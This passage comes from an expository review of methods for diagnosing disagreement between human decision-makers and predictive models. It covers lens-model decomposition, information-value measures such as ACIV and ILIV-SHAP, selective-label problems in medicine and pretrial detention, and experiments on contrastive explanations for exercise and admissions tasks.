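A perfectly consistent person with a somewhat different policy (G = 0.8 and R₁ = 1) would produce the same correlation. Comparing weights would help explain this person's disagreements with the model. Dhami and Olsson call it "false disagreement" when people agree in principle but apply their policies inconsistently. In "false agreement", people with different policies give the same answers.

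Correlated features can also hide a difference in policy. If one physician relies on creatinine and another on urea, and the two values have a correlation of 0.9, then G is 0.9. The physicians will seem to have nearly the same policy until they see patients in whom one value is high and the other normal. In a 1975 experiment that Dhami and Olsson review, Brehmer found that people agreed more when the features were correlated, even though their policies had converged less.

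The second term matters when neither side is a weighted sum. If G is 0.7 and both R values are 0.8, the first term is 0.45, and a C of 0.5 would raise the total to 0.63. C could be positive because a physician and a neural network respond to the same combination of features, or to something visible in both the patient and an X-ray but absent from the list of features. Dhami and Olsson warn that C is hard to interpret. A value near zero might mean that the remainders are random, or that both sides use regular but unrelated rules that the equations don't include.

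Because the lens equation uses correlations, it ignores any constant difference. A physician whose estimates were always 10 points below the model's would have a correlation of 1 with it and still order fewer visits. The equation also does not name the features responsible for a low G. For that, an analyst can go back to the one-case split and see how its parts vary. If the features are uncorrelated with one another and with the inconsistency, the variance of the gap is

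Var(M − J) = Σ (wᵢ − bᵢ)² Var(dᵢ) + Var(e)

In the hospital example, suppose prior admissions, age in decades and the laboratory result each have a standard deviation of 1, half the patients live alone, and the physician's inconsistency has a standard deviation of 5 points. Prior admissions then account for 35% of the variation in the gap, living alone for 17%, age for 13% and inconsistency for the remaining 35%. Showing this physician how the weights differ could address at most about two thirds of the variation.

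### Conflict between two people

Hammond and Brehmer used the lens model to study how two people with different policies try to settle their disagreements, long before researchers compared people with machine-learning models. Hammond proposed in 1965 that such conflicts could arise from the way people think about a problem, even when their motives and values are the same.

Dhami and Olsson describe the standard experiment. Two participants first learn a judgment task separately, with training that teaches them to rely on the features differently. The experimenter then brings them together without telling them that their training differed. For each new case, both make a judgment and announce it, discuss any disagreement until they reach a joint answer, and then privately record what they now think. If there is a correct answer, the experimenter then reveals it.

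Brehmer found in 1969 that the participants' policies became more alike, but their disagreements shrank very little because the participants also became less consistent. The lens equation shows how this can happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two people start with a policy similarity (G) of 0.4 and a consistency (R) of 0.95 each, which gives an agreement of 0.36 if C is zero. After many cases, G has doubled to 0.8 but each R has fallen to 0.7, so agreement has risen only to 0.39.

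According to another study by Brehmer (1972), people give up their old policy faster than they learn to apply a new one. In between, they have no settled policy and judge inconsistently. Consistency also depends on the task. When the features predicted the outcome poorly, pairs agreed less, mainly because each person was less consistent, not because their policies differed more.

The experimental setup may have helped the conflict persist. McCarthy (1977) pointed out that these experiments required participants to agree while also giving them feedback on the outcome, and argued that the feedback made them adapt to the task instead of to each other. Brehmer's findings partly support this, since participants changed their policies mostly to become more accurate and tended to compromise when they had no feedback. McCarthy's criticism applies more to what the experiments show about willingness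 to compromise than to the finding that people can become inconsistent while changing their policies.

The differences between participants were also artificial and recent, because training had created them. Dhami and Olsson note that Brehmer's 1976 review found many of the same results in real tasks, where people used policies they already had. But such research declined sharply after that review, so most of the evidence is old.

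Hammond and Brehmer also built a computer program called POLICY, which let people express their policies, compare them, change them and see how the changes would affect the conflict. Dhami and Olsson report that this kind of feedback can help people reduce conflict faster. It may help because people can see that their policies have converged even when their answers still differ.

When a person disagrees with a fixed model, only the person is likely to become erratic, because the model does not change while the person learns. But the person might still go through the same transition. If comparing weights with a linear model raised G from 0.7 to 0.9 while the person's R fell from 0.8 to 0.65, agreement would rise only from 0.56 to 0.59. Researchers who measured agreement soon after the comparison could conclude that it had no effect, even though the person's policy had changed considerably.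 To tell the difference, they would have to refit the person's weights and keep measuring after the person has had time to practise.

### Rules for where two deciders differ

Analysts can also look for the kinds of cases on which two sides disagree, without assigning points to each feature. Manchanda and colleagues did this for every pair of Harris County magistrates. They ran one magistrate's cases through the many small trees fitted to each of the two, took a vote within each set of trees, and marked the cases where the two votes differed. They then searched for conditions under which the votes usually differed, using FP-Growth, an algorithm that finds combinations of features that often occur together.

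Three numbers describe each rule. Support is the share of cases that meet its conditions, confidence is the share of those cases on which the two sides disagree, and lift is the confidence divided by the overall rate of disagreement. The rule about defendants aged 24 or younger has a support of 0.18, a confidence of 0.94 and a lift of 1.67. The fitted models for this pair therefore disagree on about 56% of all defendants (0.94 divided by 1.67), so much of the 94% is not specific to young people. A rule for a different pair has only one condition, that the defendant has at most one past crime, and covers 62% of cases. Its confidence is 0.75, compared with an overall disagreement rate of about 0.52.

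These rules are easy to read and can combine features, such as a charge of family assault and a new offence on pretrial release. They do not show which magistrate is more lenient, how far apart the two are, or whether either relied on the features named. For example, a rule about age could reflect a disagreement over something else that is common among young defendants.

No two magistrates ruled on the same case, so the disagreements are also between models of the magistrates, and errors in the fitted trees will appear as disagreements between people. For every pair of the 21 magistrates, the search kept up to 50 rules in each direction for each length from one to three conditions, or as many as 63,000 rules in total. The most striking rules from a search that large will tend to look stronger than they would on new cases.

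In *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions*, Tan, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) compared COMPAS scores for 1,000 defendants with predictions by online workers, 20 of whom had judged each defendant from a short description. They converted the workers' votes into a risk score on the same scale as COMPAS. The two scores were almost equally accurate, but their correlation was only about 0.52.

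To find out why, the team fitted the same type of model to both scores. This type of model has a separate curve for each feature, so it can represent a risk that rises steeply at first and then levels off. The number of prior offences was the most important feature for both scores, and age was second. Counting how many of the top two features the scores shared would therefore have shown complete agreement. But the people gave prior offences and the seriousness of the charge more weight than COMPAS did, while age had a similar effect on both scores.

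COMPAS and the people disagreed about whether a defendant was high risk in 32% of cases, and the pattern of disagreement fit the difference in their weights. COMPAS tended to give the higher rating to defendants aged 24 to 48 with no prior offences, while people tended to give it to defendants over 32 with two to five prior offences. (The paper's table and appendix both list the second group as older than 32.5, though one sentence in the text describes it as younger.) Many defendants with these same characteristics nevertheless received matching ratings.

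Tan and colleagues also fitted decision trees directly to the difference between two scores, which avoids modelling each side first. The trees for the difference between COMPAS's scores and people's scores split on prior offences and age, but not on race. As a check on the method, the team compared workers who had been told the defendants' race with workers who had not. The tree for that difference split on race first. Workers who knew the defendants' race scored white defendants 0.16 points lower and others 0.14 points higher on a ten-point scale. The method therefore detected the one piece of information the experimenters had changed, even though its effect was small. Different workers took part in the two versions, so the size of the effect is less certain.

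The human score averages the judgments of 20 workers without experience in criminal justice. Averaging removes most of each worker's inconsistency, so a single worker would probably disagree with COMPAS more often and for less consistent reasons. A judge might also rely on features that the descriptions left out.

Describing clearly where COMPAS and the people differed did little to show which to follow. COMPAS was right and the people wrong for 16.2% of all defendants, and the reverse was true for 15.9%. The defendants in these two groups had similar ages and numbers of prior offences. The team then trained models on the disputed cases to combine both scores with the defendants' features. Given one defendant who reoffended and one who did not, the best of these models ranked the reoffender higher 60% of the time. A model with the people's score and the features, but without COMPAS, did so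 59% of the time, a difference well within the margin of error.

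## When a difference in features is a reason to reconsider

As with COMPAS, a clear description of a disagreement does not show which side is right. If a physician learns that a model relied on urea and she did not, she has a reason to reconsider only if certain other things are true, and the contrast does not show whether they are.

### What a difference warrants

Suppose a model recommends admitting an emergency patient with bleeding in the gut, but a physician would send her home. Urea is the largest difference between their assessments, because it added 15 percentage points to the model's estimate of her risk and nothing to the physician's.

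The physician may have overlooked the result. Digested blood raises urea, so a high value is a warning sign and the physician should raise the estimate. The right increase depends on how much urea adds to the prediction given what the physician has already considered, so it may not be 15 points.

One side may also have used a feature that does not predict the outcome. If urea and serious bleeding went together in the model's training records only by chance, the physician was right to ignore urea. Likewise, a physician who was reassured by the patient's calm manner should stop counting it if calm patients need treatment as often as anxious ones. The physician's estimate will then depend on the remaining evidence, and it may still be far from the model's.

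Private information can justify keeping the original judgment. For example, the physician may know that the patient has had kidney disease for years and that her urea is always this high, but the record doesn't mention it. The model's 15 points are then appropriate for the average patient with that urea value but too high for her. Private information justifies keeping the judgment only if it bears on the outcome and the physician adjusts for it by roughly the right amount.

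In another version of the case, the physician ignored urea but had already counted the patient's black stools, which are also a sign of digested blood. The contrast would then show two differences in opposite directions. Adding 15 points for urea would count the same blood twice. So if the two estimates are still far apart, the physician should look for the reason in the other features.

Finally, the model may be predicting something other than what the physician is trying to achieve. It might estimate the chance that the patient will need a procedure to stop the bleeding, while the physician knows the patient would refuse one. The physician can then accept the model's estimate and still send the patient home.

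An attribution can't show which of these situations applies, because it describes only the model. The Shapley formula doesn't include the real outcome. If someone shuffled the outcomes among the patients before training, SHAP would still divide each of the model's estimates among the features, and the shares would still add up. Testing the model on new patients would expose that fault. But even in an accurate model, the most important feature may add nothing to what this physician already takes into account.

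### The value of a feature beyond the person's decision

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, measure a feature by how much it could improve the decisions a person already makes. They start with a payoff S(d, ω), which is a score for making decision d when the outcome turns out to be ω. A signal V is any piece of information, such as a feature, a model's prediction or a person's decision. The value R(V) is the best average payoff that anyone could achieve by seeing V and nothing else:

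R(V) = E[ max over d of E[S(d, ω) | V] ]

Reaching this payoff requires knowing exactly how V relates to the outcome, so R(V) is a ceiling and makes no claim about how people behave. For a person whose decisions are D, the agent-complementary information value, or ACIV, is

ACIV(V; D) = R(D and V) − R(D)

Suppose a physician sends a nurse to every discharged patient who lives alone and to nobody else. A decision to send a nurse scores 1 if the patient would otherwise return to hospital within a month, and 0 if not. The scores are reversed for a decision not to send one.

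| Physician's decision | Prior admissions | Patients | Would return without a visit | Best decision given both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit (lives alone) | Many | 50 | 45 | Visit |
| Visit (lives alone) | Few | 50 | 30 | Visit |
| No visit (lives with others) | Many | 50 | 30 | Visit |
| No visit (lives with others) | Few | 50 | 5 | No visit |

Someone who knew only the physician's decisions could do no better than follow them. Following them would be right for 140 of the 200 patients, so R(D) is 0.70. Someone who also knew about prior admissions would also send a nurse to the patients in the third row and be right for 150 of the 200, or 0.75. The ACIV of prior admissions is therefore 0.05.

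Living alone and prior admissions predict the outcome equally well, since either one by itself allows 140 correct decisions. But living alone has an ACIV of zero, because the physician's decisions already reflect it. A SHAP chart for a model that used the two features equally would show them as equally important, although only prior admissions could improve this physician's decisions.

ACIV can miss a person's errors because R(D) measures the best payoff anyone could get from knowing the person's decisions, not the payoff the person achieved. A physician who was always wrong would have the highest possible R(D), because anyone who knew this could reverse each decision and always be right. Every feature would then have an ACIV of zero, even though the physician badly needed to reconsider. To catch this, an analyst should also compare R(D) with the person's actual payoff.

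A feature may also be valuable only in combination with another. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, give an example that amounts to predicting whether two coin flips differ, where seeing one flip doesn't help unless you also see the other. To account for this, they use the Shapley rule to divide the payoff, rather than a model's output, among the features.

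With real data, an analyst has to estimate these values. The analyst fits one model to predict the outcome from D and V and another to predict it from D alone, then compares the payoffs from the best decisions under each. The estimate can vary a good deal with the type of model fitted. For the information value of the same chest X-rays, Guo, Wu and colleagues got 0.076 with a neural network, 0.086 with linear regression and 0.108 with an ensemble of decision trees.

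### From a value to an explanation

ACIV is an average over many cases, but a physician wants to know about the patient in the next room. The instance-level version, ILIV, looks only at cases in which the signal has a particular value v. It measures how much an ideal decision-maker would gain in those cases from believing that the signal is v′, on top of knowing the person's decision:

ILIVᵛ(v′; D) = rᵛ(v′; D) − rᵛ(∅; D)

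Here rᵛ(v′; D) is the average payoff in those cases for someone who sees the person's decision and believes v′, and ∅ means no signal. The two values can differ, so ILIV can also measure the harm from a wrong or incomplete signal.

ILIV-SHAP uses ILIV to score features. Suppose a model predicts a house's price from its size and quality. The method first calculates the model's average prediction given neither feature, only the size, only the quality, or both. It then calculates the ILIV of each of these four predictions, using houses that have the same full prediction as this one. As in ordinary SHAP, each feature's score is the average of the increase from adding it first and the increase from adding it second. The scores are in units of payoff instead of dollars.

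Under this definition, a feature affects the score only through the prediction it produces, which is awkward for explaining disagreements. If size and quality each add $20,000, knowing either one leads to the same partial prediction, so the two get equal scores even if the person had fully accounted for the size and never considered the quality.

A simple case shows how little the person's decisions can matter. Suppose the payoff is the negative of the squared error, the model adds up separate contributions from unrelated features, and the ideal estimate, given the person's guess, rises by β dollars for each extra dollar the model predicts. The score then works out to

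ILIV-SHAPᵢ = β² × (this prediction − average prediction) × SHAPᵢ

The person's decisions affect only β, which is the same for every feature. More complicated models will depart from this formula, but it shows that ILIV-SHAP is not designed to identify which features the person missed. An analyst who wants to find those features should calculate the ACIV of each feature separately.

### The house-price experiment

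Guo, Wu and colleagues tested ILIV-SHAP with 421 people recruited online in the United States. Each participant guessed the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, from six features, then revised the guesses after seeing a model's predictions. The researchers relabelled two of the features, the year of remodelling and a rating of materials and finish, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and altered their scales, so people could make little use of them.

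One model used all six features, with noise added to lower its accuracy. The other used only the four that people could understand. Their average errors were almost the same, at 14.3% and 14.5% of the price, but the six-feature model could improve people's guesses much more, with an ACIV of 4.61 percentage points of error compared with 2.00 for the other. Participants saw the prediction alone, with SHAP values, or with SHAP values and highlights on features whose ILIV-SHAP score was above a threshold. The table shows how far their average error fell, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

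| Model | No explanation | SHAP | ILIV-SHAP and SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six features | 5.96 (5.50 to 6.42) | 5.88 (5.47 to 6.28) | 6.94 (6.50 to 7.38) |
| Four features | 6.33 (5.90 to 6.76) | 6.22 (5.71 to 6.72) | 5.31 (4.80 to 5.83) |

With the six-feature model, the highlights improved people's guesses by about one point more than SHAP alone did. SHAP alone did no better than no explanation. With the four-feature model, people who saw the highlights improved the least. Highlights may therefore do harm when the model has less to add.

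The experiment gave weaker support to the idea that ACIV can identify the more helpful model. Across all three conditions, error fell by 6.24 points (5.99 to 6.50) with the six-feature model and 5.96 points (5.68 to 6.24) with the other, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.555). Without highlights, people did slightly better with the model that had the lower ACIV. Guo, Wu and colleagues also examined older data on four other tasks and concluded that ACIV predicted how much a model would help. But performance improved two and a half times as much on the task with the lowest ACIV, which was about cities, as on one about census data.

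It's also unclear why the highlights helped. No group saw highlights based on ordinary SHAP values, so perhaps any method of highlighting a few important features would have worked. The intervals are probably too narrow, because their widths match a calculation that treats each person's 12 guesses as independent.

The researchers acknowledge that they built the complementarity into the experiment. All participants had trouble with the same two features, whereas physicians differ in what they overlook. The ILIV-SHAP scores were also based on guesses from a separate group, so a participant who had worked out what Feature Y meant could still see a highlight based on other people's ignorance of it, the usual problem with modeling people as an average. The method also requires the true outcomes of past cases, which are easy to get for house sales but often missing in hospitals and courts.

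### Deepfakes and chest X-rays

Guo, Wu and colleagues also applied the framework to an earlier experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes, before and after seeing a model's prediction. They compared the information value of the model's predictions and of people's judgments with that of all the recorded information, including seven hand-labelled features of the videos. The model's predictions contained about 65% of the available value, and people's first judgments about 15%. After people saw the model's prediction, their judgments contained about 30%, less than half as much as the prediction itself.

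Analyzing individual features is more useful for deciding what a person should reconsider. Knowing whether a face flickered could improve people's judgments more than the model's predictions, so people would probably benefit from looking for flicker. Knowing whether a person with dark skin was present could improve the model's predictions more than people's judgments, but Guo, Wu and colleagues caution that this label records a subjective impression and should not support a causal interpretation. Seeing the model's prediction barely changed how much most features could still improve people's judgments, which suggests that people adopted some of the model's answers without learning to use the evidence behind them.

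For chest X-rays, the team compared five models with radiologists' written reports. Every model contained at least 20% of the available value that the reports lacked, and the reports also added something to every model. But the comparison reduced each report to "positive", "negative" or "uncertain", so some of what the models seemed to add may have been in the full text. The outcome also came from blood tests for heart problems, whose results a radiologist describing an image is not necessarily trying to predict.

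Guo, Wu and colleagues suggest checking many payoffs when it is unclear which one is right, as when a hospital doesn't know how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. One of the five X-ray models could add the most to the reports under every payoff they tried, so a hospital could prefer it without deciding how to weigh the two errors. If the ranking had changed with the payoff, the hospital would have had to make that decision first.

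### Outcomes that nobody observed

A decision often determines whether anyone learns the outcome. Emergency physicians decide whether to test a patient for a blocked artery in the heart, and only a test can confirm one. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) studied 246,265 emergency visits to a large hospital, of which only 2.9% led to a test. They used a model to predict what a test would find. Physicians tested only 38.3% of the patients with the highest predicted risk.

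The physicians could see how patients looked and what their electrocardiograms (ECGs) showed, and the model could not, so the remaining disagreements were not necessarily mistakes. The model's predictions implied that testing the high-risk patients whom physicians had left untested would find about ten times as many blockages as the tests already done, which the researchers considered implausible. Some patients had ECG recordings on file, and adding these to the model lowered its risk estimate for 97.5% of them, including all of the highest-risk untested patients. The physicians were therefore partly right to disagree with the model.

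Mullainathan and Obermeyer checked whether the physicians were entirely right by looking at what happened to untested patients over the next 30 days. In the highest-risk group, 15.6% died or had another major cardiac event, above the 2% at which clinical guidelines recommend considering a test. The physicians had underestimated these patients' risk, though the model had overestimated it.

Many of the patients had not received an ECG, a cheap and harmless test that physicians order at the slightest suspicion of heart trouble. This suggests that the physicians missed the danger, rather than recognising it and judging the patients too frail for treatment, which would be a difference in aim. The researchers also compared shifts whose staff happened to order more or fewer tests. High-risk patients who arrived during the shifts with the most testing were 2.5 percentage points less likely to die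 within a year.

Physicians tested many low-risk patients who gained little from the tests, and too few high-risk ones. Being paid for each test could explain too much testing, but it can't easily explain both patterns together, which suggests that physicians misjudged risk. When researchers compared the features that predicted physicians' tests with those that predicted blockages, they found signs that physicians gave too much weight to chest pain. This difference in features is a reason to reconsider because outcomes support it. Chest pain is still a valid warning sign, so the advice would be to give it less weight, not to ignore it.

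Pretrial detention presents a similar problem. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) studies judges who decide whether to detain defendants based on the risk that they will fail to appear in court. A model that predicted new arrests could disagree with such a judge without either being wrong. Even a model that predicted failure to appear could learn only from defendants whom judges had released.

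Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of 100 similar defendants and 12 of them fail to appear. Nobody knows what the other 40 would have done, so the failure rate if all 100 were released could be from 12% to 52%. If the court assigns cases at random and a more lenient judge releases 90 of 100, of whom 27 fail to appear, the rate must be between 27% and 37%. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses such differences between decision-makers, but considers the assumptions needed for an exact answer too strong. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise gives only a range when the judge may have seen information that the algorithm lacks.

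Rambachan (2022) points out in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* that researchers usually know neither what decision-makers want nor what information they have. He works out assumptions under which data can still reveal systematic mistakes, and derives a statistical test for them. He estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make such mistakes when predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics (quoted in Courthouse News, *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*). The test assesses a judge's decisions over many cases, so a judge who fails it may still be right in any particular disagreement with a model.

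### Testing for private information

Experts often say that they know something the data do not show. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test of this claim, ExpertTest. If an expert uses only the recorded features, their decisions should be unrelated to the outcomes among cases with identical features. The test pairs cases with the same or nearly the same features and swaps the expert's two decisions in about half of the pairs, chosen at random. It repeats this many times and counts how often the swapped decisions do as well as the real ones. If they almost never do, the expert probably used information beyond the recorded features.

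The team applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the gut. The recorded features were the nine in the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk that includes urea and black stools but not blood-thinning drugs. Physicians admitted 86% of the patients and were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and missed hardly any more of the patients who needed care.

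Decisions can be less accurate than a simple rule and still contain information that the rule lacks. Judged by accuracy alone, the physicians had little to add, but swapping their decisions within 1,000 pairs of patients with identical features would have increased the number of errors in 42 pairs and reduced it in only 2. If the physicians had known nothing beyond the nine features, the two numbers should have been about equal.

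This gives a physician who disagrees with the score a reason not to defer to it automatically. It is weaker support for any particular disagreement, since most swaps made no difference. The extra information might also be in the patient's full record, where a better model could use it. With hundreds of features, few patients would match closely, so the test would have trouble detecting anything.

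ExpertTest also assumes that the decision does not affect the outcome. Admitting patients could make them more likely to receive a procedure, which would make the physicians look better informed than they were. Alur and colleagues argue that this is a minor problem here because a specialist usually decides on the procedure after an emergency physician admits the patient. But the specialist knows that the patient was admitted, and this may influence the decision.

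### Counting the same evidence twice

Even a good reason to reconsider can lead a person to change their mind too much. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A physician and a model each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. Given a single positive result, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both results are positive and their errors are independent, it is 83.1%. But if both rely on the same laboratory result, so that the model's result always matches the physician's, the second positive adds no information and the chance is still 6.5%. A physician who assumed the errors were independent would believe it was 83.1%.

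Treating overlapping evidence as independent is called correlation neglect. Amin and colleagues show that the benefit of seeing a model's answer is the value of its new information minus the cost of using it badly. In their main example, the person and the model each average a set of clues about some quantity, and the overlap λ is the share of the model's clues that the person already has. For a person who neglects the overlap, the average squared error is

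1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

Here τ₀ is the precision of what everyone knew beforehand, τ_H is the precision of the person's clues, and τ_A is the precision of the model's clues. Higher precision means less error. The second term is zero when there is no overlap.

If τ₀ and τ_H are both 1, the person's error without the model is 0.500. Suppose a fairly weak model has a precision of 0.5, and the person already knows 70% of its clues. Using the model could reduce the person's error to 0.486 if they allowed for the overlap, but would increase it to 0.512 if they ignored the overlap. If the overlap were only 20%, a person who ignored it would still reduce their error to 0.432.

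In this setup, seeing the model's answer always helps the person if the overlap λ is below one half. Above that, it helps only if τ_A is greater than (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1), which is 0.8 for a 70% overlap. Once τ_A passes about 1.06, the model does better alone than the person does with its help. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation will eventually outperform assisted people as models improve. This depends on people continuing to double-count the shared evidence, because a person who combined the evidence correctly would never do worse than the model alone.

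These results are theoretical, and people can also make the opposite mistake of giving a model's new evidence too little weight. Still, the results suggest that comparing features can be useful even when the person and the model agree. If a physician and a model both recommend admission, and both rely on signs of digested blood, the model's agreement should add little to the physician's confidence. Amin and colleagues suggest interfaces that separate a model's new information from what the person already has. To build one, a designer would need to estimate how much the information used by real people and models overlaps, which Amin and colleagues leave to future work.

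## Two tested ways of showing the difference to the person

To show people how their reasoning differs from a model's, a system first needs some idea of what they think. It can predict this from other people's decisions or ask the person directly. One team of researchers tried prediction with exercise choices, and another asked people to weigh the features of university applications.

### Predicting the person's choice

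Participants in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she enjoys group and indoor activities. The system recommended pilates and stated that many people would choose resistance training. It explained that resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. The researchers wanted a task that involved several competing considerations, as choosing a medical treatment does, but required no medical training.

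The first of the system's four parts is a task model, which scores each exercise for a character and recommends the one with the highest score. The score is a weighted sum of seven features. Two cover whether the exercise is too hard or too easy for the character, three the goals of fitness, muscle and flexibility, and two preferences about company and about being indoors or outdoors. One of the researchers, an expert in human movement, ranked exercises for 12 characters, and the team fitted the weights to those rankings. When the team left out one character at a time and fitted the weights to the rest, the weights put pairs of exercises in the expert's order 86% of the time.

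The second part is a model of the person. It uses the same features, but its weights come from the unaided choices of 20 online workers. Each worker chose exercises for only five characters, so it models the average worker rather than any individual. When given one exercise that a worker had chosen and one they hadn't, it scored the chosen one higher 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The incorrect exercise that it scores highest becomes the foil, the alternative that the explanation compares with the recommendation.

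The third part, the contrast module, works out how the two exercises differ:

Δ = wₑ ∘ g(x, fact) − wₑ ∘ g(x, foil)

Here x is the character, g lists the seven feature values for that character and an exercise, wₑ lists the expert weights, and ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry. An entry in Δ is positive if the recommended exercise is better on that feature and negative if the foil is better.

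Finally, a language model, GPT-4, turns these entries into prose. It was instructed to acknowledge the foil's advantages in the first sentence and then explain only the features that favour the recommendation. It also added facts that link a feature to the character, such as the fact that cardio helps with weight loss. One researcher read all the explanations used in the experiment and found no major errors, though GPT-4 sometimes mixed up indoor and outdoor preferences.

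The workers' weights determine which exercise becomes the foil, but the formula for Δ uses only the expert's weights. The explanation therefore shows how two exercises differ by the expert's standards, not how a person's weights differ from the expert's.

Suppose pilates scores 0.5 for building muscle and 1 for flexibility, resistance training scores 1 for building muscle and 0 for flexibility, and the two exercises are otherwise equal. The table uses invented weights to show how much each feature favours pilates for the expert and for two other people.

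| | Weight on muscle | Weight on flexibility | Muscle | Flexibility | Total in favour of pilates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 2 | 3 | −1 | +3 | +2 |
| Ana | 4 | 1 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| Ben | 7 | 3 | −3.5 | +3 | −0.5 |

Ana and Ben both choose resistance training. Ana gives flexibility much less weight than the expert does, so an explanation about flexibility addresses most of her disagreement. Ben gives flexibility the same weight as the expert does and differs only in caring more about muscle. He would still receive the same explanation, because Δ depends only on the character and the two exercises. Subtracting his contributions from the expert's would have shown that the whole difference comes from muscle.

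A third person might share the expert's weights but wrongly believe that resistance training improves flexibility as much as pilates. The explanation would correct this person's mistake. But it could remind Ben of something he already knew without showing him why the expert disagrees. The method is therefore better suited to teaching people about the task than to explaining why a particular person disagreed.

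### What people learned about exercise

The experiment included 628 people in five groups. All chose exercises for five characters without help, then for 14 characters with whatever help their group received, and then for five more without help. One group never received help. Another saw a one-sided explanation, which listed the merits of the recommended exercise and mentioned no alternative. The other three groups each saw a contrastive explanation with a different foil: the predicted choice, a randomly selected exercise, or the participant's own choice, made before the recommendation appeared. The researchers simulated the AI to control its mistakes, and its recommendation was right for 10 of the 14 characters (71.4%).

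| Help received | Share correct afterwards, without help | Share of wrong recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Contrast with the person's own choice | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| One-sided explanation | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| None | 0.32 | Not applicable |

All the figures account for people's scores on the first five characters. The group with predicted foils later scored significantly higher than the group with one-sided explanations, but the difference of 0.08 is less than half a question on a five-question test. People given one-sided explanations did not learn significantly more than people given no help.

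While people had the AI's help, the type of explanation made little difference to their accuracy. The share of correct choices was 0.56 with predicted foils, 0.57 with people's own choices as foils and 0.58 with one-sided explanations, compared with 0.31 for people without help. Anyone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 0.71.

The correct answers came from the same expert weights that generated the explanations, so a higher score means people's choices moved closer to one expert's. This seems a reasonable standard, since another person who identified as an expert in the field scored 96% on the task. But the final test came straight after the practice, so it can't show whether the improvement lasted. With predicted foils, participants more inclined to consider opposing views also benefited more, scoring 0.52 on the final test compared with 0.42 for those less inclined.

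### Did predicting the foil help?

Comparing the groups with predicted and random foils is the cleanest test of whether predicting people's choices helps. Both groups saw the same layout and the same kind of explanation, and only the choice of foil differed. The group with predicted foils scored 0.06 higher, but the difference was only marginally significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.09). The plausible effects ranged from almost nothing to half a standard deviation. If the true effect is near the bottom of that range, a designer could compare the recommendation with any reasonable alternative, without a model of the person.

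Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the gap was small because even a random exercise suited the character in some way. A random medical treatment would often be absurd, and a physician would learn nothing from seeing it rejected. This is plausible, but a fairer comparison in medicine would be with the task model's second-best treatment, which requires no data on people. In the exercise task, the task model's second choice matched the predicted foil about 63% of the time. None of the five groups saw explanations that always used this second choice, so the experiment can't show whether predicting people's choices works better than using the model's second choice.

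If a more relevant foil helps people learn more, they should learn most when the foil is their own choice, because that involves no prediction error. But the group that saw this foil scored 0.43, not significantly different from the groups that saw predicted foils or one-sided explanations. This doesn't refute the idea, because the group's experience also differed in other ways. When a participant's choice matched the recommendation, they saw a one-sided explanation instead. People in this group also reported feeling less competent and less free than people who saw a predicted foil from the start, perhaps because they kept seeing their answers criticized.

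The predicted foils may also not have represented people's choices well. For 50 new characters, the model of the average worker picked the same exercise as the task model 60% of the time, although individual workers were right only about 30% of the time. Averaging seems to have removed many of their mistakes. When the two models agreed, the system used the average worker's predicted second choice as the foil, but still told participants that "many people" would choose it.

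Seeing a foil made participants more likely to choose it when they rejected the recommendation, but they chose random foils about as often as predicted ones. This is another hint that the predictions may have been poor, since we would expect people to choose well-predicted foils more often. The explanations may have hidden this preference, though, because they gave reasons against the foil.

### Wrong recommendations

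Contrastive explanations did not make people better at rejecting wrong recommendations. One likely reason is that the foil was also wrong for the four characters the AI got wrong. The researchers made the AI recommend the average worker's most likely mistake and used the next most likely mistake as the foil, so even participants who compared the two carefully were choosing between wrong answers.

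The overreliance figures are also hard to interpret, because some people would have made the same popular mistake without help. People's accuracy on these four characters is more informative. It was 0.29 without help and 0.14 with it, so wrong recommendations roughly halved people's chance of being right. In a hospital, the foil would sometimes be the correct answer, because the physician would be right and the model wrong. The explanation would then present the advantages of the wrong treatment over the right one, and this experiment does not show how people would respond to that.

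### Asking the person to weigh each feature

In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) asked people for their reasons instead of predicting their choices. Participants judged whether a US university would admit an applicant, based on a profile with ten features, including grade point average (GPA), test scores, field of study and the strength of the recommendation letters. The profiles were synthetic, and a linear model trained on them predicted the outcome.

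Each feature has a slider, which the participant moves to show how much that feature raises or lowers the applicant's chance of admission. The slider values add up to an overall estimate. The participant sees the model's estimate and its SHAP values, converted to the same percentage scale, only after submitting their own estimate. The system then invites the participant to discuss features on which the two differ, and both can revise their feature contributions.

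Earlier research suggests that people are poor at describing how much weight they give each feature. The sliders avoid part of this problem because they determine the overall estimate, so the stated contributions must match it. But the sliders could also change the judgment they were supposed to record, because a participant who builds an estimate one feature at a time may reach a different answer than they would have by just reading the application.

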